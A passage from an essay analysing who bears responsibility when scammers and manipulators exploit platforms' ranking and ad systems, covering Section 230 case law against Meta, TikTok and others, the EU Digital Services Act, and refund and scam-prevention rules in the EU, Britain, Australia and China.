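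That objection has less force for an operator that chose the objective criminals exploit and earns money from their ads. An ad auction can also help a scammer find likely victims, whereas a dark entrance doesn't help a robber find the tenant who is easiest to rob. Section 449 prevents the operator from using the scammer's crime as an excuse when that crime was the reason to take precautions. Whether the operator was negligent still depends on what precautions were reasonable.

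### The case against holding operators responsible

Operators serve billions of people who do nothing wrong, and precautions cause some of them to lose time, money or an audience. The volume of material also makes it unrealistic to check everything. After an Italian judge convicted three Google executives over a video that showed students assaulting a disabled person, critics said that the company couldn't realistically approve every upload and that the verdict threatened freedom of expression.

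Schiffrin and Stiglitz reply that an operator's profits grow with its volume, so it can afford to check more as it grows. This answers the objection about cost but not the one about accuracy, because spending more doesn't make every doubtful ad easy to judge. The Hand formula can include honest users' losses in the burden, which then limits the operator's duty without removing it.

The threat of liability could also make operators remove too much. An operator that pays for the harm it allows, but not for the lawful speech it deletes, has a reason to delete anything doubtful. Spier and Van Loo give an example of content that is worth 15 to users and 30 to the operator but does 40 of harm to others. Keeping it is better overall, since its total value of 45 exceeds the harm. But an operator that has to pay for all the harm would lose 10 by keeping the content, so it removes it.

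Spier and Van Loo suggest charging the operator only for the *net* harm, which is 40 − 15 = 25. The operator then gains 5 by keeping the content. This works only if someone can put a value on the benefit to users, which is especially hard for political speech. They also suggest holding operators liable only when they were negligent, and giving users notice and a chance to appeal before removing them.

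Over-removal is a serious danger for speech but a smaller one for commercial ads, which an operator can hold for review without silencing anyone's opinions. Some remedies don't remove anything. When Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, for example, people could still post whatever they had before.

People can game any measurable objective, so exploitation alone doesn't prove that an operator was careless, and it would be unfair to blame an operator for failing to anticipate a completely new trick. But some objectives are far easier to exploit than others, and an operator might deserve blame for one with no protection against even simple abuse. Facebook came fairly close to this when it counted a one-character comment as 15 likes.

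Blaming the operator as well doesn't make the wrongdoer less guilty, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide. A burglar is just as guilty if a guard sleeps through the burglary. Whether people would in practice blame scammers less is an empirical question. Scammers could tell themselves that the platform approved their ads, the police could leave fraud to the companies, and victims would have good reason to pursue whoever has the most money. Spier and Van Loo would keep primary responsibility for damages on the wrongdoer and make the operator liable for the remainder.

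### Many hands

Even if an operator is responsible, it may be hard to say who within the company is. One team chooses the signals, another trains the prediction models, another sells the ads, and executives set revenue targets. Philosophers call this *the problem of many hands*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

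Thompson recommends describing a failure more specifically. It would be hard to name the person at Facebook who made European politics nastier. But one identifiable person, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly decided not to extend a change to other kinds of posts if it lowered engagement too much, even though the change had reduced false content.

Blaming only the company treats everyone who works there as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson criticizes the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for declining to blame individuals. Its report found that "information was not shared", but reformers can't tell from that whose job they need to change.

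Some harm will still be too large to trace to individual mistakes. For those cases, Thompson proposes appointing particular people to look for flaws in how an organization works and to fix them or recommend fixes. A feed's operator could make one person responsible for the side effects of its ranking weights. That person would need the authority to change a weight even if engagement fell, because otherwise they would only take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent.

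### Once the operator knows

An operator's responsibility changes once it has found and measured the exploitation. Before that, critics can say only that it should have expected the problem. Afterward, it has estimates of the harm, and its own experiments may show what it would lose by fixing the problem. If it then keeps the objective unchanged, it is choosing to accept the harm, even if it would prefer that nobody exploited the system.

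Operators often know roughly how many of their users are adversaries, but not which ones. An operator that is unsure about a particular advertiser has reason to look more closely before banning it, but can still predict quite well how much fraud a lenient policy will let through.

Giving so much weight to what operators know could discourage them from looking for misuse. Much of the case against Meta rests on its own estimates of scam revenue, which the public saw only because Reuters obtained them. A company that never made such an estimate might look better while doing less to protect its users. It would be fairer to hold every operator responsible for what reasonable checks, such as examining a random sample of its ads by hand, would have revealed.

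## How the law assigns responsibility

Lawmakers and courts have divided responsibility between operators and adversaries differently. American courts mostly ask whether a claim against an operator is really about someone else's content. The European Union requires the largest operators to examine their own ranking and ad systems, and a few newer laws specify who must refund scam victims.

### Section 230

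The main obstacle to suing an operator in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under it, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Congress was responding to a 1995 New York decision that treated Prodigy, an early internet service, as the publisher of a libelous message because Prodigy had removed other messages as offensive. The decision gave services a perverse incentive to remove nothing, which Congress wanted to end.

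The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, hears many of the cases against large operators. It applies Section 230 if the defendant runs an online service and the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A plaintiff can therefore get around Section 230 mainly by showing either that the operator broke a duty that doesn't come from publishing, such as a promise, or that it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

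Responsibility is hard to assign under this scheme when an adversary exploits a system's objective. A scammer supplies the false promise, but the operator's auction determines who sees it, and the operator's software may write some of the text. Most of the cases depend on whether ranking, targeting and ad creation are the operator's own conduct or only ways of publishing what others provide.

### The Supreme Court in 2023

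The Supreme Court has had one good chance to answer that question but did not answer it. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by hosting and recommending its posts.

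The Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Taamneh*, without relying on Section 230. Aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong. The companies' software matched all kinds of content with users likely to want it, and the plaintiffs didn't allege that it gave the Islamic State special treatment. The Court returned *Gonzalez* to the lower court without deciding what Section 230 covers, because that complaint seemed to fail for the same reason.

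*Taamneh* makes neutrality a strong defense, but adversaries exploit that neutrality. An ad auction that targets likely responders for every advertiser will also target them for a scammer. The Court suggested, however, that a platform might be liable if it consciously chose to promote a particular group's content. An operator that knowingly protects a fraudulent advertiser's account would be closer to that conduct than one whose software failed to detect the fraud.

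### Scam ads and broken promises

Christopher Calise paid for a car-engine assembly kit that he saw advertised on Facebook, and it never arrived. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her toddler that looked nothing like the one in the ad. They alleged that Meta had solicited advertisers in China despite knowing that nearly 30% of those advertisers' ads broke its rules.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the plaintiffs' claims against Meta for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, because those claims would require Meta to vet other people's ads, which is a publisher's job. But their contract claims could continue, because Meta had allegedly promised in its terms to act against harmful content, and that duty would come from the promise rather than from Meta's role as a publisher.

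Judges have since disagreed about whether Meta made such a promise. When *Calise* returned to the trial court, the judge found that Meta's terms created a duty to act on scam ads (Courthouse News). In *Bouck v. Meta*, a judge in the same district read the terms as merely aspirational. In a suit by users who had lost money to fake ads, Meta told the Ninth Circuit in September 2026 that its terms "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping every misleading item away from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

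Contract law is a weak way to protect users. It holds an operator responsible for what it promised, so the operator's easiest response may be to promise less.

### When the operator's software makes the ad

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, sued Meta over ads in which scammers pretended that he endorsed their cryptocurrency schemes. He alleged that Meta's tools combine advertisers' images, text and audio and favor the versions people are most likely to respond to. In 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case, holding that this allegation raised a factual dispute about whether Meta had helped create the ads. The case has moved to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

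Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg on March 24, 2026 show how much a case can depend on what the plaintiff alleges the software did. Both involved ads for Chinese penny stocks that scammers inflated and then sold. Goldman (2026) compares them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg held that if this was true, Section 230 didn't protect Meta, because Meta had created the language from the scammers' idea. He let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud go ahead (Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads that misused their likenesses. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers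 alone had made the ads unlawful and Meta's tools for spreading them were neutral.

Meta also argued in *Bouck* that it didn't know about the fraud, since software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the judge rejected this argument too quickly. Operators now leave much of their screening to software, and courts haven't worked out when a company knows something that only its software has processed. I agree that the question is hard in general, but it seems easier when the software has already given an advertiser a high probability of fraud and the company has decided how to treat advertisers at that level.

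On June 11 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars most large class actions under state law over false statements connected with trading in nationally listed securities. The investors had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the false ads, but that argument made their case about Meta's own false statements to people buying stock. On July 17 another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. Neither judge decided whether Meta had written false ads or was at fault.

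The securities law wouldn't block a suit over an undelivered toy, and it may not block one that three users filed in September 2026. They say that scammers they met through Facebook and Instagram ads had them send money or cryptocurrency to fraudulent accounts (MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026)). Their complaint alleges that Meta helped create the ads as well as target them.

Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes the resulting distinction as technical, with audience targeting on the protected side. Under these rulings, Meta could be liable for writing a false sentence but not for finding the people most likely to believe it. The distinction is a poor guide to how much harm the operator's software does. In the earlier example of a fake investment, choosing the audience alone raised the number of responses from ten to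 about 104.

### Whether a recommendation is the operator's own speech

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different view of recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, to a ten-year-old girl who died trying it. The court let her mother's suit continue. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which treated platforms' choices about arranging posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own expression, it isn't information "provided by another".

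This reasoning has two difficulties. In *Moody*, the Court expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, with no regard to content standards, and a pure engagement ranking might be one. Operators could also argue that if ranking is their speech, the First Amendment limits what a court can punish them for, so a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 this way may still face a constitutional defense.

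The Ninth Circuit kept to its older view in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, decided on April 28, 2026. Two Rohingya women sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a proposed class. They argued that Facebook's 2009 algorithm had promoted hatred because it drew more engagement, and that users had learned from the resulting likes and comments to post more of it.

This describes fairly well how engagement ranking goes wrong, but the court held that the conduct described was publishing. In earlier cases, it had treated matching users with content as publishing even if the users didn't ask for the content. It also held that Facebook hadn't materially contributed to the posts, because the women didn't allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular ones. The court accepted the allegations as true only for the appeal, so it didn't decide whether Facebook had contributed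 to the violence.

All three judges nevertheless thought the Ninth Circuit's past decisions had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would follow *Anderson*. In her view, a recommendation conveys the company's own message, and recommending is more like matchmaking or direct marketing than publishing. Judge Ryan Nelson would return to the older distinction between publishers and distributors, such as bookstores. Distributors are liable only if they knew or should have known the material was unlawful. He would more readily remove protection from modern personalized algorithms, which he called "incomprehensible, sometimes even to their own designers" (MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*). Berzon saw no good reason to treat simpler algorithms differently.

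The women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). In November the court was still applying the same precedents in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a ruling that doesn't bind later cases. A woman said that Instagram's recommendations had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people. The court rejected her claims about recommendations and about Meta's failure to verify users' identities and ages. It allowed her claim that Meta lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because better reporting tools wouldn't necessarily require Meta to monitor content.

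A victim of a scam ad could try the same argument. In the Ninth Circuit, a claim that Meta should have verified its advertisers would probably face the same objection as the identity claim. A claim about reporting tools that don't work has a better chance, although the victim would still have to prove that a working tool would have prevented the loss. The Rohingya women had complained that they could post in Burmese but report posts only through an English menu. Their lawyers hardly argued the point, so the court treated it as forfeited.

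### A defense instead of an immunity

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit decided what happens when a trial judge rejects a Section 230 argument. Thousands of plaintiffs, including states and school districts, allege that social media companies designed addictive products and failed to protect young users. The trial judge dismissed some claims and let others continue, and Meta and TikTok appealed immediately.

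On August 10 the court held that Section 230 is "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". Someone with immunity from suit, such as a government official in certain cases, has a right not to face trial, and an appeal afterward would come too late to protect that right. A company with a defense can appeal after losing. The court noted that Congress has expressly granted immunity from suit in other laws but not in Section 230.

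The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers addictive design. Judges can still dismiss weak claims at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*, or give a company permission to appeal early. If a judge does neither, the company has to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting this outcome, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

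Critics argue that Section 230 is useful because it allows early dismissal. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick recalls a court's 2008 warning that websites could otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". A website may prefer to delete a disputed post immediately rather than litigate for two years, even if it expects to win. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope adds in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that Meta can afford such lawsuits but smaller services can't.

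This objection is serious for a small forum that hosts political arguments, but weaker for Meta's ad business, where the company holds the main evidence. Without discovery, a plaintiff can rarely learn how the ad auction treated a particular scammer, and the public has depended on leaks.

Other cases about the design of social media can involve large sums. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that New Mexico had won almost $950 million from Meta by August 2026, through a $375 million jury verdict and a judge's order for a $567 million fund for young people's mental health.

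### Suits by a state, a county and a consumer group

Public authorities and consumer groups have begun suing Meta over scam ads. The Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026, and Santa Clara County in California filed a similar case in May. On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

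Rhode Island accuses Meta of breaking the state's consumer protection law by profiting from scam ads while telling users it was keeping them safe. Its complaint draws on the internal documents that Reuters obtained. The state also alleges that Meta's AI tools helped some scammers, and cites over 2,000 versions of one ad that offered to reverse Alzheimer's in 45 days. It wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

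These are allegations, and Meta calls the reporting behind them selective. It says it fights scams aggressively because its users don't want them. Section 230 is also at issue in the Consumer Federation's case. The group replied in July that Meta might like "sweeping immunity" but the law doesn't grant it (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

Rhode Island has some advantages over the investors in *Bouck*. A claim that Meta misled people about its own safety work concerns Meta's statements rather than an advertiser's. The state also sued in its own courts, which don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. But the state will have to show that Meta's statements were false or misleading, not just optimistic, and Meta can point to the many scam ads it removes.

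### The European Union's duty to examine the system

European law also protects services that host other people's content, but less completely. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor content.

The DSA also imposes duties that don't depend on any single post. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. They must consider how their recommender and advertising systems affect those risks, as well as "intentional manipulation of their service", including through fake accounts and automation.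 Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing their algorithms.

Article 34 of the DSA comes close to requiring operators to plan for adversarial Goodhart. An operator can't defend itself by saying that its objective treats all content alike, because Article 34 covers what happens when people exploit that objective. The DSA also gives operators less reason to avoid looking for misuse, since failing to measure a serious risk is itself a violation.

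The European Commission enforces these duties against the largest companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of about $160 billion in 2024, the maximum fine would be almost $10 billion. This is more than the $7 billion a year that Meta estimated it earned worldwide from its higher-risk scam ads, although a company will also consider how likely the maximum fine is.

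Enforcement has been slow:

- *TikTok*: The Commission opened a case on December 17, 2024, eleven days after the Romanian court annulled the presidential election. It is examining whether TikTok properly managed the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender, as well as its rules on political ads.
- *X*: In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million. One reason was that anyone could pay for a "verified" check mark without a meaningful identity check, which made impostors harder to recognize. The decision didn't concern how X ranks posts.
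- *Meta*: The findings of December 2026 on scam ads are preliminary. Meta can contest them or offer binding changes before the Commission decides.

The Commission has not yet shown in a final decision how much manipulation an operator must prevent. The Digital Services Act requires "reasonable" and "proportionate" measures, which leaves room for argument. Each operator first assesses its own risks, and independent auditors check that assessment every year, but the operator pays them. Fines go to the public budget, not to victims. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach, but each user would have to prove that the breach caused the loss.

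The EU's Court of Justice has gone further on personal data. Its *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 concerned an ad, placed anonymously on a Romanian marketplace, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace had to identify ads containing such sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. The marketplace couldn't rely on the protection for hosts. The judgment doesn't cover every scam ad, but it requires some checks before publication, whereas the Ninth Circuit treats whether to make such checks as a publisher's protected decision.

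### Payment rules and refunds

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed on new rules for payment services. A bank will have to refund a customer who was tricked by someone impersonating the bank, if the customer reports the fraud promptly. An online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to reimburse the bank. Companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms and search engines will have to show that they are authorized to offer those services.

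Suppose a scam ad causes €200,000 of losses that banks must refund, half of them after a bank has warned the platform, and the platform earns €5,000 from the ad after the warning. Without the new rule, the platform would gain €5,000 by ignoring the warning. Under the rule it would also owe €100,000, so it should remove the ad immediately. It would still owe nothing for the €100,000 lost before the warning, so the rule encourages platforms to act on warnings far more than to find scams themselves.

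The threat of a large bill could also make false reports against competitors more effective, so platforms will need to trust warnings from banks more than anonymous ones.

### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to reduce illegal content from users, including fraud. It separately requires the largest social media and search services to keep out fraudulent paid ads, but that duty depends on further steps by the regulator, Ofcom, so Meta faced no fine for scam ads when Reuters tested its checks in Britain. Fines under the act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

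British victims are more likely to get their money back from a bank. Since October 2024 banks have had to refund most people who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious transfers. The platform that showed the ad pays nothing toward the refund, so it has little reason to change its ad auction.

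Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, spreads the duty more widely. It allows the government to designate banks, phone companies and digital platforms, which must then take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Companies that fail can face fines of about A$50 million or more. Victims can complain to a dispute service or sue, and several companies can share the loss. This fits the way scams work, since a scam may involve an ad, a message and a bank transfer, each giving a different company a chance to stop it. But shared responsibility can lead to long arguments over whose failure mattered most.

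China's rules mainly target the people who do the manipulating. The country's Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits false commercial promotion and helping another business with it, for example by organizing fake reviews. Fines can reach 2 million yuan (about $280,000). The ban seems to clearly cover a vendor that publishes invented expert reviews so that AI assistants will recommend a product. Advertising rules also require businesses to label ads, but GEO vendors avoid doing so by presenting paid articles as independent.

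AI companies in China face less legal risk from users harmed by a false answer. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a user's claim over a chatbot's wrong information about a university, holding that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. That case involved an ordinary error with no adversary, and a provider that ignored a well-known kind of manipulation might be at fault. Punishing GEO vendors is worthwhile, but the incentive to manipulate answers remains as long as assistants rely on agreement among many pages.

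### Who pays, and for what

| Rule | Who pays | Trigger | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contract claim (*Calise*) | Operator | It breaks its own terms | An enforceable promise, a breach and a loss |
| US claim over ad-making (*Forrest*, *Bouck*) | Operator | Its software helps create the unlawful part of an ad | A material contribution, plus fraud, negligence or another wrong |
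| US state consumer law (Rhode Island's suit) | Operator | It deceives consumers or treats them unfairly | A breach of the state's law |
| EU Digital Services Act | Operator, as a fine | It fails to assess or reduce serious risks | Inadequate assessment or measures |
| EU payment rules | Bank first, then the platform | The platform leaves up fraud it knows about | Knowledge and failure to remove |
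| British refund rules | Sending and receiving banks | A customer is tricked into a transfer | An eligible fraud |
| Australian scam framework | Any designated company at fault | It fails to take reasonable steps | An unreasonable failure, and a loss if a victim sues |
| Chinese competition law | Seller or GEO vendor | False promotion, or help with it | Misleading promotion |

### What each approach encourages

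The American rulings may lead operators to change the wrong part of the system. Meta could reduce its legal risk under *Forrest* and *Bouck* by switching off AI-written text for new advertisers while leaving its targeting and auction unchanged. That would do some good, since Meta would no longer write those scammers' lies for them, but a scammer can easily use another company's chatbot.

If more courts followed *Anderson*, operators would have a reason to examine what their rankings promote. They might also stop recommending lawful posts about subjects that could lead to lawsuits, such as drugs, suicide or war, even when the posts help people. This is the best argument against removing Section 230's protection from all recommendations. Judge Nelson's distinction between publishers and distributors would do less damage, since a company that didn't know and had no reason to know about unlawful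 content wouldn't be liable. The distinction could still encourage operators to remove anything that someone complains about.

The EU's approach avoids some of these problems because regulators judge the system without deciding who is liable for every post. An operator can comply by changing a ranking weight or verifying advertisers, without deleting lawful speech. But the approach gives regulators a lot of influence over what people see, and a government could misuse a vague duty to protect "civic discourse". Courts can review the Commission's decisions, though usually years later. The duty may also become a paperwork exercise if the Commission checks whether companies have written thorough assessments rather than whether the harm has fallen.

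Refund rules have the clearest effect on incentives, because a company's costs rise with the victims' losses. They work best for scams, where a bank can measure the losses, and are of no use for a hateful post or a manipulated election. For paid ads, I favor something like the Australian approach, in which the platform shares the loss if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The rule should treat the platform's own fraud estimates, as well as outside warnings, as evidence of what it knew, and should let advertisers appeal if they lose their accounts. The Hand formula could help decide which precautions are reasonable, and smaller services would owe less because they have fewer means to detect fraud.
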